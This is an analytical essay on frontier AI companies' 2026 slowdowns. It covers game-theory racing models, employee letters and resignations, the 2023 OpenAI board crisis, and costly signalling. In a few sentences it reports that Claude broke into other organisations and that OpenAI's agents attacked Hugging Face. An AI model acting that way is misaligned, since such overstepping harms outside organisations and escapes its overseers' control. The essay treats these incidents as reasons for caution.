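Anthropic's caution might at first seem to explain Google's success in November. Google launched Gemini 4 Neon, a model for programming and autonomous agents, on 18 November. Eleven days later, developers on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models, spent more on Google's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in 2026. Google's share of spending on the two companies' models was 51.5% that day, up more than 10 percentage points in a week, according to CFi.CN's *Gemini模型表现突出 谷歌AI支出反超Anthropic* (2026). A month earlier, its share was about a quarter, according to Zonebourse's *Google bouscule la domination d'Anthropic dans l'IA* (2026).

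The delay to Anthropic's pretraining can't have caused this, because a run started on 1 November would not have produced a model ready for customers by the end of the month. Anthropic's pause in releasing some finished models might have contributed, since Constantin (2026) confirms in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that some launches slipped. But the company still had new products to sell. Tech Trenches, a blog critical of Anthropic, lists Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 among the company's releases on 9 November. The simplest explanation is that many developers preferred Google's new model. OpenRouter's head of insights credited Gemini's performance on complex programming tasks more than its price, although Neon costs 25% less than Claude Opus 5.5.

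The figures are also too few to establish a trend, since they cover one platform in the days after a launch, when developers are probably trying something new. EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026), which dates the lead a day later, cautions that this result does not measure the companies' total revenue. Large businesses had shifted to Google much less. Anthropic had 55% of their spending on models they access through their own software, and Google had 9%, according to an estimate that Zonebourse attributes to the investment firm Menlo Ventures.

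Even so, the episode suggests that some customers can switch within weeks, which makes a late release risky but also lets a company recover. In July, Google was months behind schedule with Gemini 3.5 Pro, and some of its engineers and managers were worried because OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing better models. By the end of November, Google was ahead on OpenRouter. Google can survive a bad half-year more easily than Anthropic because it has a lucrative advertising business and designs its own chips. But its recovery suggests that a company that falls a few months behind may still catch up.

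### Six weeks and the size of a lead

Six weeks could be nearly half of a company's lead over its closest American rival, but the gap with China is longer. In October, about eight months after Anthropic first had a model of Mythos's class, the company said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. On a broader measure, Epoch AI estimated at the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023. Six weeks would use up about a fifth of that lead.

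These fractions are an upper limit for a delay like Anthropic's, because the rest of the research continues. The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic would lose only two or three days in the race to automate research, even if its next big model reached the market six weeks late. Most of the commercial cost will also come later. Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic's existing models remain on sale. Customers will therefore notice the delay only when the next generation would otherwise have appeared. Even so, Tech Trenches found the delay among the risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October, which warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

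A company can't measure its lead very well. It can test its own unreleased models but sees only what its rivals have released, which may be months behind what they are using internally. Its estimate is therefore more likely to be too high than too low, and if it slows down for as long as it thinks its lead allows, it may fall behind.

### Two companies deciding whether to slow

Axios describes the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone may be safer if all slow down but any company that slows alone risks defeat. In a true prisoner's dilemma, though, a company would rather carry on even if it knew its rival was going to slow. Executives who say they would slow if others did are describing an easier problem, which game theorists call an assurance game.

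The payoffs below are for two companies, A and B, with A's listed first in each pair. These numbers and the variations that follow are invented.

| | B slows | B carries on |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 8, 8 | 1, 6 |
| A carries on | 6, 1 | 4, 4 |

A does best by doing whatever B does. If B slows, A gets 8 by slowing and 6 by carrying on. If B carries on, A gets 1 by slowing and 4 by carrying on. The same is true for B. Both companies prefer the outcome where both slow (top left), but if both are carrying on (bottom right), either would lose 3 by slowing alone.

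What A should do depends on how much it trusts B. If *p* is the probability that B will slow, A does better by slowing when

8*p* + 1(1 − *p*) > 6*p* + 4(1 − *p*)

which means that *p* must be above 60%. Two companies that would both like to slow can therefore end up racing because each thinks there is only an even chance that the other will join in.

If getting ahead of a cautious rival were worth 10 instead of 6, this would be a true prisoner's dilemma, and in a single round A would race even if it trusted B completely. Repeated play can change that. Suppose the companies face the same choice with every new model, and each slows until the other races, then races from then on. By racing first, A gains 2 once (10 instead of 8) and loses 4 in every later round (4 instead of 8). A does better to keep slowing if the chance of another round is above one in three. If B took an extra round to notice,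 that chance would have to be above 58%.

Self-accelerating research weakens this kind of cooperation. A company that expects the next model to put it permanently ahead, or expects its rival's next model to do so, has little reason to worry about retaliation. Companies could more easily build a habit of matching each other's slowdowns now, while they still expect many more rounds of competition.

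A danger that threatens both companies also changes the choice, but only if A can reduce it by slowing. If each company that carries on adds a danger that lowers both companies' payoffs in the original table by 4, A should slow whatever B does. When B carries on, for example, A gets 1 − 4 = −3 by slowing and 4 − 8 = −4 by carrying on.

The result is different if one company carrying on is enough to cause the whole disaster. Suppose both companies lose 8 if either carries on. When B carries on, A gets −7 by slowing and −4 by carrying on, so it should still carry on. This is what people mean when they say that someone else would build the dangerous system anyway. But mutual restraint is now worth far more to A, so it should slow if the chance that B will do the same is above 23%, compared with 60% before.

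A developer with a large lead loses less by slowing alone. If A would still be ahead after a slowdown, it might get 5 instead of 1 when B carries on, more than the 4 it gets from racing. A should then slow whatever B does. In the original game, B would respond by slowing too, to get 8 instead of 6, and both companies would reach the best outcome after only one of them had taken a risk. In the prisoner's dilemma, B would keep racing to get 10 and use the time to catch up. A leader considering a slowdown therefore needs to know how its rivals rank these outcomes as well as how far behind they are.

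### A race with more teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competing teams would give up in a race to build a very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its speed is its capability minus its safety level. The fastest team wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster, so a level of 0.4 means a 60% chance of disaster.

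A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with no enmity doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

By cutting its safety a little, a team raises its chance of winning but makes a disaster more likely if it does win. The authors look for the point where no team could do better by changing its own choice alone (a Nash equilibrium). If nobody knows how capable any team is, themselves included, each team chooses

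safety = maximum capability / (number of teams × enmity)

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. Extra teams make the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win, so its own precautions are less likely to matter, while extra speed helps it as much as before.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, the outcome depends on the gap between the two best teams:

leader's safety = lead / enmity

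again up to a limit of 1. Here the lead is a gap in capability instead of a length of time. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. To overtake it, the second team would have to cut its own safety below 0.2, which would give it less than a 0.2 chance of a safe victory. By letting the leader win, it gets 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. It therefore has no reason to overtake, but it would if the leader became any more careful.

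This specifies how much caution a lead allows, given the enmity between the teams. The leader could double its safety by doubling its lead or by halving the enmity.

The chances of disaster below follow from the model's equations when the maximum capability is 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
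| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The danger is lowest when no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own, which surprised the authors. Teams that know they are almost level have a strong reason to take risks, and a team that knows nothing can't tell when a risk is worth taking. But real developers know their own capabilities, and frontier developers also have a rough idea of everyone else's, which puts them somewhere between the last two columns. For them, more openness would make no difference at full enmity and would reduce the danger at moderate enmity, because a leader that knew it was well ahead could be careful without falling behind.

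The percentages are not forecasts, since nobody knows how to measure enmity or how much a given amount of safety slows a developer down. The most important assumption here is that there is a single winner and only the winner's precautions count. If a misaligned model could do just as much damage after another company had reached the same capability first, a careful winner would protect nobody unless it could then defend everyone else or persuade its rivals to stop.

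### Spending the lead

Defenders of Anthropic's strategy want a careful company to lead because it can influence the others and has time to slow down near the most dangerous stage. Scott Alexander's objection to unilateral stopping depends on this argument, as does Anthropic's policy of tying its promised delays to its lead. Amodei says that a leading company can push others more strongly towards safer practices, and that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission.

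Amodei concedes that being ahead also accelerates the whole field, which has to be weighed against any caution the lead later allows. If a careful company builds a three-month lead, for example, its rivals might work harder to catch up and reach dangerous capabilities a month sooner than they otherwise would have. If the company then uses all three months for safety, it reaches the dangerous stage at the same time as its rivals, a month earlier than anyone would have without its efforts. It has gained three months to work with more capable models, which may be worth the acceleration, but the world has a month less to prepare.

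A company that values its lead because it leaves time for caution always has a reason to put off using it. The next models will be more dangerous than the present ones, so the lead seems more useful later. When those models arrive, the same reasoning applies to the ones after them. Faster progress strengthens the temptation to wait, because a three-month lead covers twice as much progress when research moves twice as fast. A chief executive could sincerely intend to use the lead at the right moment and never do it.

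It can make sense for a company to save some of its lead, since safety research may achieve most shortly before models become dangerous. But competitors may catch up while it waits. Suppose a month of lead would be worth twice as much to safety a year from now as it is today. If the company has a 60% chance of losing its lead before then, a month saved is worth only 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 of a month used now. With that doubling in value, the company should save only if it has at least an even chance of still being ahead. The events of 2026 give little reason for confidence that it would be. Google went from being months late to taking the largest share of developers' spending on OpenRouter in less than five months, and a Chinese company nearly matched Mythos in its most alarming skill within eight months.

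The company may also have less to lose than it fears. In October, Amodei said that Anthropic's strategy works only for a company at the frontier. A month later, he added that it still works to some extent, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. If he is right, a company that drops from first place to a close second loses some influence but can still set an example.

A company could avoid the problem by setting a rule in advance to give up a little of its lead on every frontier model. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period works this way. The wait is short, but it doesn't depend on the company's leaders deciding, with a promising new model in front of them, that it is time to be cautious.

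### Would a less careful rival take over?

A leading developer that slows down does not necessarily slow its rivals. If the delay is shorter than its lead, it still reaches dangerous capabilities first and has had more time to prepare. If the delay is longer, a rival gets there first, and the danger then depends on how careful that rival is.

Say there is a 10% chance of disaster if the careful company arrives first at full speed, 8% if it arrives first after a slowdown, and 20% if the less careful rival wins (more invented figures). If *q* is the chance that the slowdown loses the leader its place, slowing reduces the overall danger when

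8(1 − *q*) + 20*q* < 10

which requires *q* to be below one in six. A company that is several months ahead could slow for six weeks with some confidence. One that is a few weeks ahead probably couldn't, at least on these numbers. If the rival were just as careful as the leader, with a 10% chance of disaster, the slowdown would be worthwhile at any *q* short of certainty. The argument against slowing alone therefore depends on how large the difference between the companies really is, and each company is inclined to think well of its own precautions.

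That difference is hard to judge from outside. Google has not publicly slowed anything. Constantin reports that on 29 November, the day before Amodei announced Anthropic's delay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for Gemini's progress. This is some reason to fear that Google would not use a lead over Anthropic to slow down. But a company's reputation for safety is a poor guide to who will slow down next, since OpenAI announced a pause in training before Anthropic did, even though many people had considered OpenAI less cautious.

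A slowdown could also speed up rivals by sending them customers and staff. The 2026 spending figures show that customers can switch companies quickly, but not that they switched because a company had slowed its research. The slowdowns lasted from days to a few months and usually stopped only part of a company's work. Anthropic kept most of its spending share on Vercel's gateway through its delays, and OpenAI released a successful model soon after its August pause. These cases are fair evidence that a company can survive a short, partial slowdown, but there is no comparable evidence about a company that restricts its own research for half a year while its rivals carry on.

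Estimated delays from waiting periods suggest that a developer with a lead of a few months could stay in first place if it alone adopted a short waiting period, but that with a much longer one it would need its American rivals to join in, or a law to make them. Gould and Bostock estimated that a 14-day period would cause a delay of 37 days, which is shorter than a three-month lead over other American companies. They estimated that a 60-day period would cause a delay of more than four months, which would put a company with that lead behind its closest rival. If every American developer had to wait 60 days, none would lose ground to another, and a seven-month lead over China would shrink to about three months.

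## Do employees push companies to slow down or to speed up?

A company that slows its research may lose staff to faster rivals, but one that carries on may lose staff who think it is being reckless. Executives have to take both risks seriously because few people have trained a frontier model. Much of what those people know isn't written down, such as which methods look good in small experiments but fail in large ones, and a rival that hires them gets that knowledge too.

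Researchers can easily change employers in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. State law has long voided most non-compete clauses (promises not to work for a competitor), so a researcher can leave one company and immediately join another, provided she takes no trade secrets. John Schulman co-founded OpenAI, left for Anthropic in August 2024, and left Anthropic about six months later for Thinking Machines, a start-up run by OpenAI's former chief technology officer. In July 2026, his name came first on the staff letter about preparing to slow AI down.

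### Who signed the July letter

That letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asks the American government to help develop tools for an international slowdown, without saying when anyone should use them. thezvi thinks this is why so many people could sign, since they only had to agree that a slowdown might one day be necessary.

Many of the workers' bosses also signed the letter, so it is hard to see it as pressure on them. The signers included Amodei and four of his co-founders, Pachocki and Mark Chen, who lead research at OpenAI, and Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief AI scientist. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios. Both OpenAI and Anthropic quickly endorsed the letter, though OpenAI wrote only that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". The letter contained no demands on either company, so they could endorse it without changing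 what they did.

The other signatures say more about what staff think. Thezvi reproduces a count by Andrew Trask from the first day:

| Employer | Signatures | Staff, according to LinkedIn | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The organisers seem to have focused on senior people, so many other employees may never have considered signing. Still, the signatories are small minorities. In a plain-text copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*, 267 of the 1,134 entries are anonymous, which suggests that nearly a quarter of the early signatories preferred to withhold their names even from a request their own employers supported.

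Signatories also wanted quite different things, as The Decoder noticed from their comments, so a company trying to do what they asked would have trouble working out what that was. Dean Ball of OpenAI, quoted in thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, has in mind a temporary slowdown to a pace still much faster than today's. His colleague Micah Carroll thinks the world may soon urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Drake Thomas of Anthropic puts the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at roughly 40%, though he says his numbers change from day to day.

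In September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused training partly in response to the letter. OpenAI's first steps began on 20 July, eight days before the letter appeared, so the letter can't have prompted them. It could have contributed to Anthropic's measures in August, but those also followed the discovery that Claude had broken into other organisations.

The letter may have mattered more by showing staff how many of their colleagues agreed with them. Schulman says he signed because it helps create common knowledge, where everyone knows that everyone else knows coordination may be needed. An engineer who suggests delaying a training run risks less if the chief scientist has already said publicly that a slowdown may be needed. Schulman also went further than the letter, in that he wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

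### Leaving in protest

Jacob Coxon had signed the letter as an Anthropic employee. He resigned on 8 September, writing on X that OpenAI and Anthropic were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He was 27 and had spent three years working on pretraining at the two companies. The post drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.

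Coxon said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but he thought that pressure to race would eventually force it to cut corners. He had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and thought many people at OpenAI hadn't absorbed how much was at stake, whereas people at Anthropic understood it but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that he suggested a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

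Evan Hubinger replied in public that Coxon was right about the danger. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Hubinger was a senior employee who was staying, so his reply suggests that people at Anthropic can say alarming things without having to leave. It also shows the limits of speaking out, because Hubinger could already hold this view and work there.

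Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team about ten days before Coxon resigned, and was moving to METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he argues that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety, and that Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack partly by luck. *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* (Rai, 2026) lists what he wants from the companies, including disclosure of their progress towards recursive self-improvement and reports of near-misses as well as incidents.

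Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought they could build AI more responsibly elsewhere. In 2024, two key members of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI much smarter than people, quit and accused the company of putting financial gain first, according to Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026). The researcher in that headline, Mrinank Sharma, left Anthropic in February 2026 and said its safety team constantly faced pressure "to set aside what matters most".

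A resignation draws attention but is a weak way to stop a particular training run, because someone else can usually do the work. Coxon's post came in the same week that OpenAI announced its automated research intern. Amodei called for pacing later that month, but he cited faster progress and the Hugging Face attack as his reasons. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher whom thezvi quotes, makes the best case for quitting anyway. He argues that when one person or company stops, stopping becomes easier for others and more acceptable to their peers. That is plausible, but testing it would take far more than a few resignations.

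### Warnings from people who stayed

By November, some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were objecting to their companies' plans for particular models. More than two dozen people told Axios about the internal arguments. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use and whether to continue training new ones. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Several worried that executives would choose profit over safety and had become "out of touch" with the risks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*.

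An Anthropic spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and said the company might slow down or hold back releases even at a commercial cost. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could delay releases. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* also mentions Anthropic's pretraining delay. Staff may have influenced that decision, but Amodei gave other reasons for it, and we can't tell from two dozen anonymous sources how many of their colleagues agreed with them.

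The anonymity is understandable, because the law protects only some kinds of warning. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier developers to punish employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or a breach of the act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. But the act's special protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. A pretraining researcher like Coxon might not qualify, and a report that research is twice as fast as last year doesn't describe a crime or, by itself, a specific danger. An employee who reveals non-public evidence of acceleration may therefore be taking a legal risk.

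Contracts used to be more effective at keeping employees quiet. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published a letter objecting to broad confidentiality agreements, and The Hill reports that six of them withheld their names. The signatories wanted companies to promise not to forbid criticism over risks. A few weeks earlier, journalists had revealed that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, putting millions of dollars at risk, according to the notes for the podcast episode *2027 Intelligence Explosion*. OpenAI then dropped the clause and told former employees that they would keep their shares.

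### Recruits who tell rivals why they said no

Job candidates can also influence companies they never join. Amodei says that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited came because of some responsible practice. When they accept, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. He claims that after hearing this from a few candidates, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

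Thezvi likes the idea but worries that candidates may not be giving their real reasons. Someone who wants a job at Anthropic has to fit in with its culture, and praising X is one way to do so. They may then tell a rival that X was a reason for their choice even though it mattered little, which leads the rival to overestimate how much X matters for recruitment. He thinks the effects are usually good anyway.

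A company that overestimates how much a safety practice attracts candidates may still copy it, which suits anyone who wants the practice to spread. But the company is more likely to check that belief when the practice is expensive. It might publish a risk report to please a few researchers, but before delaying a training run by six weeks it would want to know whether the delay really attracts people. If it found that candidates had exaggerated how much they cared, it could drop the practice. Amodei's examples are also his own recollections, and he has an obvious interest in believing that Anthropic improves its competitors.

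Some data fit his account. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers, reported in May 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse. For Google DeepMind, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1. SignalFire also found that 80% of Anthropic's staff stayed for at least two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Anthropic's reputation for caution evidently didn't make it unattractive. But it was also growing fast, and joining a fast-growing start-up can make people rich. The figures also predate the slowdowns of 2026 by more than a year, so they can't show how researchers react when a company stops training.

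### Shares, pay and chips

Much of a researcher's pay comes as shares, which are worth more if the company grows. In September, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic as trying to convince Wall Street that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were safe. Their employees had a financial stake in convincing Wall Street.

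Shares also make people reluctant to leave, because they usually vest (become the employee's property) over time. Suppose a researcher has $4 million in unvested shares, and a slowdown would reduce the company's value by 5% (invented figures). The slowdown would cost her $200,000 on paper, while resigning would cost her all $4 million. Her shares give her a mild reason to oppose the slowdown and a strong reason to stay, whichever side she is on. Coxon gave up his shares by leaving Anthropic after four months, two months before they would have started to vest. Leaving would be harder for someone with four years' worth of shares to give up.

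A rival can remove this obstacle by paying for the lost shares. In June 2025, Altman said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta hired several OpenAI researchers that summer, including Zhao, who signed the letter a year later as Meta's chief scientist. An offer of that size could overcome most people's loyalty. But Meta was making these offers while OpenAI was working at full speed, so a company can lose people this way without pausing.

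Researchers want chips as well as money, because without chips they can't find out whether their ideas work. Zuckerberg said in 2025 that the people he was recruiting asked for as few subordinates and as many chips as possible. A researcher who specialises in very large training runs may not want to spend half a year reviewing security settings while a rival starts a run like the one she would have led.

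Whether employees would leave over a slowdown depends on what the company stops. Most researchers could keep running experiments during a 14-day waiting period or a delay to pretraining. A cap that cut research compute to a tenth would leave many people with little to do, and some would probably leave. The same cap could attract others if the freed chips went to safety research. When Jan Leike resigned as co-leader of OpenAI's Superalignment team in 2024, one of his complaints was that the team had struggled to get enough computing power. He moved to Anthropic and signed the July letter while working there.

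### Five days at OpenAI

In November 2023, OpenAI's staff helped reverse the board's dismissal of Altman in five days. Four of the six directors had dismissed him on Friday the 17th, saying, without giving examples, that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo; Tasha McCauley; and Helen Toner, later the lead author of the Georgetown workshop report on AI research automation. The other two directors were Altman and Brockman. Brockman resigned that day, and three senior researchers followed within hours, including Pachocki and Aleksander Madry, the head of the team that assessed catastrophic risks.

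Investors and employees spent the weekend pressing the board to bring Altman back. On Sunday night, the board instead appointed Emmett Shear, former chief executive of the streaming service Twitch. Shear had written two months earlier that if AI was moving at a speed of 10, it should slow to 1 or 2. Within hours, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new research group.

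By the end of Monday, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. Sutskever also signed and said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

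Employees had several reasons to sign. Many were loyal to Altman, and the board wouldn't tell them what he had done. They were also about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the deal would probably fall through if the company collapsed. Once most of their colleagues had signed, even employees who sympathised with the board had to consider what it would be like to stay after the others left.

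The episode is a poor test of how staff would respond to a safety pause, because the board hadn't asked anyone to pause. Shear said the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. WilmerHale, the law firm OpenAI hired to investigate, concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. Toner has since said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, so safety was not entirely irrelevant. But employees were defending a popular leader, and nobody knows what they would have done if he had told them to stop training for two weeks.

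The crisis shows how hard it would be for a board to impose a slowdown on a chief executive who opposed it. A board committee at OpenAI can overrule the chief executive on safety, but that power has little effect if the staff leave with him. In 2026, the chief executives supported the pauses and gave reasons for them. Nobody lost their job over it, and Microsoft did not offer to hire everyone. Pachocki, who had resigned in support of Altman in 2023, was by then arguing publicly for voluntary slowdowns.

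### When the cautious leave

If the most worried employees leave a company, it hears fewer objections. Suppose two companies each have 1,000 researchers, of whom 200 would press for a slowdown, and 100 of the first company's 200 move to the second. The share pressing for a slowdown falls from 20% to 11% at the first company and rises from 20% to 27% at the second. The total number of cautious researchers is unchanged, but if the first company was already reluctant to slow down, a slowdown that requires both companies has become less likely.

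Something like this has probably happened. Anthropic's staff signed the July letter at about three times the rate of OpenAI's, and some of OpenAI's best-known safety researchers now work at Anthropic. The signing rates exaggerate the difference if people at Anthropic felt freer to sign because their chief executive had signed. Employees who leave can also make matters worse by starting a competitor. Anthropic began this way, and in the racing model described earlier, each additional team makes every team less careful.

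OpenAI announced a pause in training before Anthropic did, despite the departures. This may be entirely because its incident was more serious. A source told Axios in August that the attack had started a broader change in how the companies thought about scaling safely, and that there was "a lot of real concern" among researchers (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, Axios, 2026). People who weren't alarmed in June could be alarmed by August, so a company's attitude can still change after its most cautious staff leave.

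Those who leave may also keep up the pressure from outside. Kokotajlo went on to lead the AI Futures Project, and Benton went to METR. But they lose daily access to the evidence. An employee who sees research speeding up can object before the next training run starts, whereas Kokotajlo has to wait for the company to publish something. If a slowdown depends on early, private data, a cautious person is more useful inside the company, provided that managers listen.

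### Did the pauses of 2026 drive people away?

The researchers who explained their departures in September 2026 said the companies were moving too fast. Coxon and Benton both left after OpenAI's two-week pause, and neither objected that anyone had been too careful. This is some evidence about the mood among researchers, but someone who quits because he misses large training runs has no reason to write a post about it, and would probably give a new employer a different reason. To find out how many people left for that reason, one would have to compare departures from OpenAI's reinforcement learning teams before and after the pause, and compare both with departures from Google, which didn't pause.

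Such a comparison would probably show little effect. Two weeks is shorter than most job searches, staff who left would forfeit unvested shares, and most research continued. Companies also told their employees why they were stopping, and after the Hugging Face attack many of them would have been more worried if nothing had stopped.

Employees would be more likely to leave during a six-month slowdown than a shorter one. Recruiters would have time to make offers, researchers would see rivals publish results they might have reached first, and any fall in the share price would mean they gave up less by leaving. The company could keep more of its people by giving them chips for safety research and telling them what has to happen before training resumes. If rivals slowed as well, employees would have fewer companies to leave for.

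## What does one company's slowdown tell others, and can anyone check it?

When a company says it is slowing down, its rivals can't tell why from the announcement alone. The company may be worried about safety, but it may also be short of chips, or have a disappointing model and want a respectable excuse for being late. Writing a blog post takes little effort, so a company could cite safety in any of these cases.

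In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence worked out when an action is more convincing than a statement. He asked how employers could recognise able workers before hiring them. A degree can show ability even if students learn nothing useful, as long as studying is harder for less able people. If employers pay graduates more, only able people will think the degree is worth the effort. Economists call an action like this a costly signal.

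Suppose, using invented figures, that a company gains 10 units if people believe it is careful, because recruits, customers and officials treat it better. A careless company loses 2 units for each week it pauses, while a careful one loses only 1 because it values the safety work it does in that time. A two-week pause wouldn't show that a company is careful, because a careless one would also accept a loss of 4 to gain 10. A six-week pause would, because a careless company would lose 12, more than it stood to gain, while a careful one would lose only 6.

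This works only if a company that doesn't mean it loses more by pausing than one that does. A company whose next model was going to be late anyway loses almost nothing by pausing. People must also be able to check that the pause is real, or a careless company could announce one, keep working and still collect the 10.

### Four ways to pay

*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report by CSET, the Georgetown centre that later held the workshop on automated research, distinguishes four kinds of costly signal by when the sender pays. The slowdowns of 2026 fit them roughly as follows:

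| Type | When the company pays | Examples from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks a public commitment | Anthropic's 14-day rule, promises to admit outside evaluators |
| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever happens next | OpenAI's two-week and 11-day training pauses |
| Instalment costs | In the future, often repeatedly | Sales lost to Anthropic's pretraining delay, each new 14-day wait |
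| Reducible costs | At the start, but it can earn them back | OpenAI's restriction of Astra, Anthropic's transfers of staff to security |

CSET's example of instalment costs is Anthropic's decision to hold back the first Claude in 2022, which meant giving up future revenue. The report contrasts this with OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, a signal that was overshadowed by the company's rush to release ChatGPT. But few people noticed Anthropic's restraint either, because the company explained it in the middle of a long document on its website. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the report, was on OpenAI's board at the time, and Altman complained to her about the comparison, so he evidently valued a reputation for caution.

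A public promise restrains a company only if someone notices when the company abandons it. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time its models reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that when a model reached the third level in May 2025, the company had not published everything it had promised about the fourth. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the promise. The change appeared in a marked-up PDF but not in the main list of revisions. Amodei calls the 14-day rule an experiment, so Anthropic could drop it with little damage to its reputation.

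OpenAI stopped training despite its sunk costs, but a careless company would probably have done the same after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic's pretraining delay may be more informative because, by the company's account, no incident forced it.

### What a rival might conclude

A pause could reassure a rival enough for it to slow down too. In the earlier example of two companies that would both prefer to slow, A should slow only if it is more than 60% confident that B will. Suppose A starts at 50%. If a company that would keep its side of the bargain is twice as likely to pause as one that wouldn't, seeing B pause raises A's confidence to 67%, so A should slow too. If it is only 1.4 times as likely, A's confidence rises to 58%, which is not enough. A pause after an embarrassing incident is probably closer to the second case, since almost any company would pause then.

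A rival could also read the pause as weakness and use the time to win customers. Or it could conclude that automated research works better than it had thought, which would make getting ahead seem more valuable. That can turn the companies' choice into a true prisoner's dilemma, in which trusting B to slow is no longer enough reason for A to slow.

That last danger comes more from the evidence a company gives for slowing than from the slowdown itself. After METR's report, thezvi observed that many readers moved their forecasts of powerful AI earlier. OpenAI and Google had their own data, so the news was probably more useful to developers further behind. A company can reduce this risk by describing the danger without explaining how it sped up its research.

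### A warning or a bid for favourable rules?

Governments were suspicious of Amodei's September call for the industry to slow down. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump rejected it, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called it an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly.

Some American critics had already accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, getting rules written to suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) describes the response to the company's June report on recursive self-improvement. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, argued that Anthropic was using fear to get rules that would suppress cheaper open-source competitors. Altman had earlier called Anthropic's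 approach "fear-based marketing". Holger Mueller, a technology analyst, wondered whether the company wanted to freeze the market while it was ahead.

Tech Trenches makes a similar case against Amodei's November proposals, arguing that a company that has just raised $81 billion can handle government testing, embedded evaluators and a wait of 60 to 90 days far more easily than a newcomer trying to reach the frontier. The blog also points to a draft bill, leaked in October, that Anthropic had been promoting privately. Under the bill, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and it would have had to show an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Two days after the leak was reported, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would revise that provision.

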